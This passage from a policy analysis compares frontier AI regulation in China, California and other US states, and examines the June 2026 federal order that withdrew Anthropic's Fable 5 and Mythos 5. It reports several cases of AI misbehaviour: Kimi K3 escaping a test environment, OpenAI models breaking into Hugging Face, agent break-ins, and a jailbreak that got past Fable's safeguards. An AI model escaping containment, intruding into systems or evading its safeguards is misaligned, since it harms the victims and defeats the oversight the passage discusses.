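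The CAC does not publish a national average clearance time. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-to-one guidance had cut the average there to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three months for a registration. Even two months is a substantial delay when a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait, or sell to businesses instead of the public.

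Clearance is weak evidence of how a company behaves afterwards. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry published the results of its inspections of cleared and registered services. More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, though the inspectors may have picked companies they already suspected. The bureau called filing an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It also found that most operators focused on preventing unacceptable output and lacked verifiable control over how their outputs and data were used.

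### What the pass marks leave out

Of the 1,130 questions that a provider must assign to particular risks, at least 850 (three-quarters) concern socialist values or discrimination. The standard has no separate category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count as prohibited content, but a provider could pass without asking any questions about them. The standard also does not require anyone to measure uplift or to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

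In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test or pass mark to this advice, and the 2025 standard's requirements and risk list omit it.

Chinese officials have since paid more attention to severe risks, but mostly in separate documents. The CAC guided the AI Safety Governance Framework, which was published in September 2024 and included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

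According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, version 2.0 of the framework recommends that developers leave sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open-source models, whose flaws can spread to every product built on them, it recommends little more than better assessment. These recommendations are not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards much faster than the United States does, and only ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer also judge that China's testing of frontier risks lags behind America's, and that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control political content.

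In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* summarises it as supporting AI development while stressing ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risk. The new provision sets no test that a model must pass.

Rules on AI agents went further in May 2026, when the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes measurable limits, it could bring loss of control into binding rules for the first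 time. A separate state-led safety benchmark for large models was being developed in July, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the risks it addresses.

In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A test that grades a chatbot's answers would not detect this kind of behaviour. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

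### Dangers that nobody has specified

China's experience is evidence that a government can require AI services to be approved before release without stopping the industry. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the middle of 2026, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models in the world. Critics of licensing can reply that nobody counts the services that companies abandoned or never tried to launch. They can also point to how the Chinese government uses this power, which lets it hold back a chatbot for unwelcome answers as well as dangerous ones. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes political requirements becoming part of the design of AI systems.

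The system runs at this scale largely because the authorities decide what counts as failure. If they consider an answer about Chinese history unacceptable, it fails, and the provider can train the model to give a different one. A regulator cannot decide in this way whether a model would help a novice grow a virus, because that depends on biology and on what novices can do.

Some mistakes are also acceptable in content tests. A chatbot that gives a few unacceptable answers embarrasses its provider, which can block the offending phrases in its next weekly keyword update, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Even if all 1,000 sampled answers were acceptable, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3 per cent, a limit far too high for failures that could kill thousands of people.

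Some severe dangers are specific enough for this kind of test. The CAC could add known biological weapons to its list, have specialists write the questions, and require a refusal rate well above 95 per cent. A limit on needless refusals would also be useful here. Anthropic's Fable 5, with its original block on biology queries, would have passed any test of dangerous biology questions but badly failed a 5 per cent limit on refusing harmless ones.

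Loss of control is harder to test for with a question bank. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also concedes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. Regulators could set a threshold for a known warning sign, such as a model copying itself, but a model might pass every such test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure.

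Discretion may help more than pass marks in that case. The CAC can withhold acceptance until it is satisfied, so it could stop a model for a reason that no standard mentions. But it would have to notice the problem first, and an official trying out a chatbot through a test account is unlikely to see what the model does as an agent with access to other computers. Broad discretion also leaves companies unsure what they must do to win approval, and makes it easier for officials to block a model for political reasons. Anyone designing a licensing system for frontier models, including the systems proposed in US bills, would have to decide how much discretion to allow.

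## California's law on published safety plans

California lets each developer choose its own tests but requires it to publish its safety plan and follow it, whereas in China officials decide which answers a model must not give and companies test for those. California adopted this approach in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. By November 2026 his administration was recommending several of the powers in that bill.

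### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, and to versions that someone else had spent $10 million or more modifying. It covered companies that did business in California, even if they were based elsewhere.

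Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. The state attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. If a violation led to harm, the fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

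SB 1047 therefore combined rules in advance with liability afterwards, as Shavell generally advises. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, point out that this liability was modest compared with other industries, covering only mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

More than 140 technology companies signed a protest letter written by the investment firm Y Combinator. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports their objections that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, that the thresholds would soon be arbitrary, and that companies might leave the state. The companies also called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", since developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. That objection is weaker against the bill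 that reached the governor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that bill required developers to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. DeepSeek's R1, released a few months later, supported his point about size. But the law he signed in 2025 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and mainly changes how much the state demands of developers above it.

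### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Stein and Harris criticised the report for barely addressing liability. Wiener then wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

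The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. R1 took about 4 per cent of the compute threshold, so a company whose largest training run was that size would have no duties under the law.

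The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
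- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm must come from a "single incident", a model could commit 1,000 unrelated frauds of $2 million each, or $2 billion in total, without coming near the limit. The second category also excludes a cyberattack that a human hacker directed step by step, however much damage it did.

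Another exclusion covers information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. At least for information, a developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by arguing that it adds little risk because a rival's chatbot gives it too.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Four concern the assessment of models: the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it reviews both before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. Four concern the company itself: how it protects its model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages the risk that a model used internally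 will evade oversight. The other two are the use of recognised standards and how the company updates the framework, which it must review at least once a year.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

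A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, because the law requires one only for deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. SB 53 alone would not have required Anthropic to tell the public anything specific about "Model 2", for instance. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

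Whistleblowers give the state another source of information about internal use. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices something alarming while training a model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

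The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to €15 million for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

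### Holding companies to their own plans

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law's implementation led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check what the companies say, and officials can then use the evidence to write better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable ones.

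But the state can punish a company for breaking its plan and not for writing a weak one. The attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise to withhold any model that scores above 80 per cent on a named test, but almost nothing the company does would break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Its lawyers have good reason to prefer the second wording, so making plans binding could lead companies to write vaguer ones.

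A company can also change its plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. But the law makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly, because employees, journalists and rivals can compare the versions.

Just before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) measured how much these plans committed companies to do. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria and scored 12 companies' frameworks on each, giving reasons and quotations for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

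No company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

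Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and scoring prose involves judgement, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. Comparing companies with each other is more informative than comparing them with aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, it would have scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. Companies could therefore have avoided much of the vagueness. Yet SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of what a framework must describe, so a company could comply with a plan that scored very badly.

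### The first year

In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official system for reporting incidents, and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

That month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

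OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies for this kind of autonomy because it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

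To settle the matter, a court would have to decide what OpenAI's plan meant and then whether OpenAI's tests were good enough. Judges often interpret ambiguous contract terms in favor of the party that didn't draft them, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should treat safety plans the same way. If they did not, companies would benefit from writing ambiguous plans. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

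OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a year later, in August, it asked for a stronger law after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

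Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much broader grounds than SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), while SB 53 offers only a civil penalty. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

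Outsiders still know little about what California has learned from SB 53, because the state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, with identifying details removed, are not due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* says the state still has to make important choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The pool of experts is small, as the study's contributors show. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another, Tino Cuéllar, works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI.

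### New York and Illinois

California's law has inspired similar laws in New York, which passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and in Illinois. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks, even as the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI.

| State | Law | Enacted | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks; 15 days to report most critical incidents; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
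| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | Published safety frameworks; 72 hours to report incidents; penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois | SB 315 | 2026 | Published safety frameworks, broadly similar to California's |

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor of California in January 2027, has acknowledged that his state's AI rules are no longer the strongest in the country.

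### The November 2026 recommendations

On 18 September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas he asked about, including a "kill switch", came from the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November he published the recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency had written with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

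Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety and security standards that every large developer must meet. State-licensed evaluators would check compliance during training, development and deployment. This system would build on SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws about independent auditors. The evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. Officials might also assign evaluators to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

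Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. If a company did not act, the state could order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

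The package also includes faster incident reporting, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and the authority to cap how much computing companies use for AI research done by AI.

These proposals imply that disclosure is no longer enough. Under SB 53, California can read a company's plan, penalise it for breaking the plan and learn of some accidents, but it cannot demand a better plan or stop a model. Companies disclosed much of the evidence for stronger rules voluntarily, and CalMatters reports that the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover many of the recent break-ins. This weakens one possible defence of SB 53, that the law was meant to produce evidence for stronger rules and that moving on to them is therefore a sign of success.

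Baseline standards would require the state to decide what to measure, a problem that SB 53 avoided. Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan and hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says companies would have to prove that they complied. If they could not, a court could block further development until they did. Whether companies could prove compliance would depend largely on how the standards were worded. A developer can prove that it ran a specified test, but even a careful developer might be unable to prove with existing tests that its model could not help make a new biological weapon.

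The shutdown power depends less on such tests. If a model is breaking into other computers, that is better evidence of danger than any test score, and officials can confirm the break-ins using logs and victims' reports.

### Objections to stronger state rules

The Trump administration's main objection is that different rules in each state would hold back American AI companies. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). The administration prefers voluntary promises, and in September 2026 leading companies signed a 308-word safety pact at the White House. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer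 Trump’s calls*.

The patchwork objection is stronger against baseline standards than against SB 53, because a company can send nearly the same safety framework to three states but cannot easily train one model to meet three conflicting standards. California could reduce the problem by adopting national and international standards where they exist, as its experts suggest.

Cost is another objection. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, though he thought they might also be necessary. The $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties if lawmakers kept it.

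Some critics doubt that more paperwork would produce more safety. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that even the existing quarterly summaries could become a formality, with companies filing them when nothing has changed and officials failing to learn from them. The state can address this only by hiring people who can analyse the summaries. Stronger rules would require many more such people, and Wiblin concedes that there are still too few qualified independent evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

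Companies could also challenge the new rules in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech, regulate activity outside California, or deny due process by letting officials shut down a model before a hearing. The right to go to court immediately after a shutdown order partly addresses the due process argument. Congress could override state rules, though Wiblin thinks this has become less likely.

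Even supporters worry that the rules will arrive too late. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that, but some may not vote for the strictest provisions. Becerra could also call a special session, in which a simple majority would be enough and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

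## The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn both models for everyone. Officials acted because someone had found a way round a safeguard. The federal government had improvised a shutdown power five months before California's officials recommended one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

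### What testers had found about Mythos

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and soon to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws.

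Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model soon afterwards. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of human work, to capture. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version captured it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

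The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. These tests measured capability, while the dispute in June was about whether safeguards could keep that capability from the public.

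### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos changed the administration's policy. Officials had considered requiring developers to submit models for review before release. But the order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made review voluntary. It directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and officials would help choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing.

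Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

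Anthropic and the government were also arguing about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

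### The bypass and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners received, but adds classifiers that send most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that requests were redirected in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

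Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else and then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

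At 1 p.m. the next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. This applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told Lutnick the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

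Nationality was a poor proxy for danger, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving every American able to exploit the flaw.

### The evidence on each side

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which got the model to look for flaws in a piece of software, something defenders do every day.

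Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the company had reviewed Amazon's report with the government, describes the findings more fully. Fable had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

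This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which someone might have used on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model could break. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the company had a lot of money at stake.

The government has not published a technical case for the order, so what is known of its reasons comes mainly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's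 models offline* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

One official told Axios that other companies' models, unlike Fable, were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is the best argument for the order, because the same safeguard flaw matters more in a more capable model. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. A company's attitude may affect how quickly it fixes a flaw, but it is not evidence that the flaw is dangerous.

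Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing body (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, since safeguards may be stronger than any competitor's and still be too weak for the most capable hacking model in the world.

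### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to a US official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July.

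By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It had agreed to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for government tests.

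A persistent user could still get past a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice somebody so persistent. Officials had reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they accepted weaker ones.

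### Reviews since June

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was the first affected. At the administration's request, the company initially limited it to government-approved partners. On 4 August several companies reviewed the voluntary framework at the White House, and those present agreed to it. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it.

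Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Smaller developers, most of whom did not take part in the discussions, may not know either. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

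One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that developers could train their models to stay just below a published threshold. That reason does not apply to the procedure, because a deadline for the government's answer or a right of appeal would not help an attacker.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, and Kessler testified that, unlike licence applications, they do not require sign-off from other departments.

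Export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks a model's weights fit the definition of technology well. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

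Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that one provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in only certain countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can distil a model by questioning it at scale, which would make access almost as good as a copy. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". His *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even if blocking Fable was justified, it was a serious problem that the government relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, and that Congress should fix this.

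### What a block should have to show

Anthropic claimed that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every frontier developer. Simple arithmetic supports the claim. If 50 teams attack a new model and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a narrow jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5 per cent. If nearly every model fails a standard, regulators cannot use it to identify the dangerous ones.

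Officials described the standard as applying only to models at Mythos's level. Applied that way, it would have stopped far fewer releases in June, but fewer models would be exempt as competitors caught up. Critics of Anthropic can also accept its prediction and draw the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can secure a model this capable, perhaps nobody should release one. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from the public until it thought its safeguards were strong enough.

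A better standard would consider how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

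By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, while a universal jailbreak of Mythos-level capabilities would score high on both. The first criterion, like other arguments from marginal risk, depends on a baseline that shifts.

In Sacks's account, the burden of proof fell on the company, which had to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. This has some appeal because a developer holds most of the evidence, but no developer can prove that its model has no undiscovered jailbreaks. It would be fairer to make the government show that a particular jailbreak gives people something dangerous they could not get elsewhere, and then make the developer show that its fix works.

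How much proof to require depends on what each mistake would cost. A block is worthwhile on a given day if

p × H > C,

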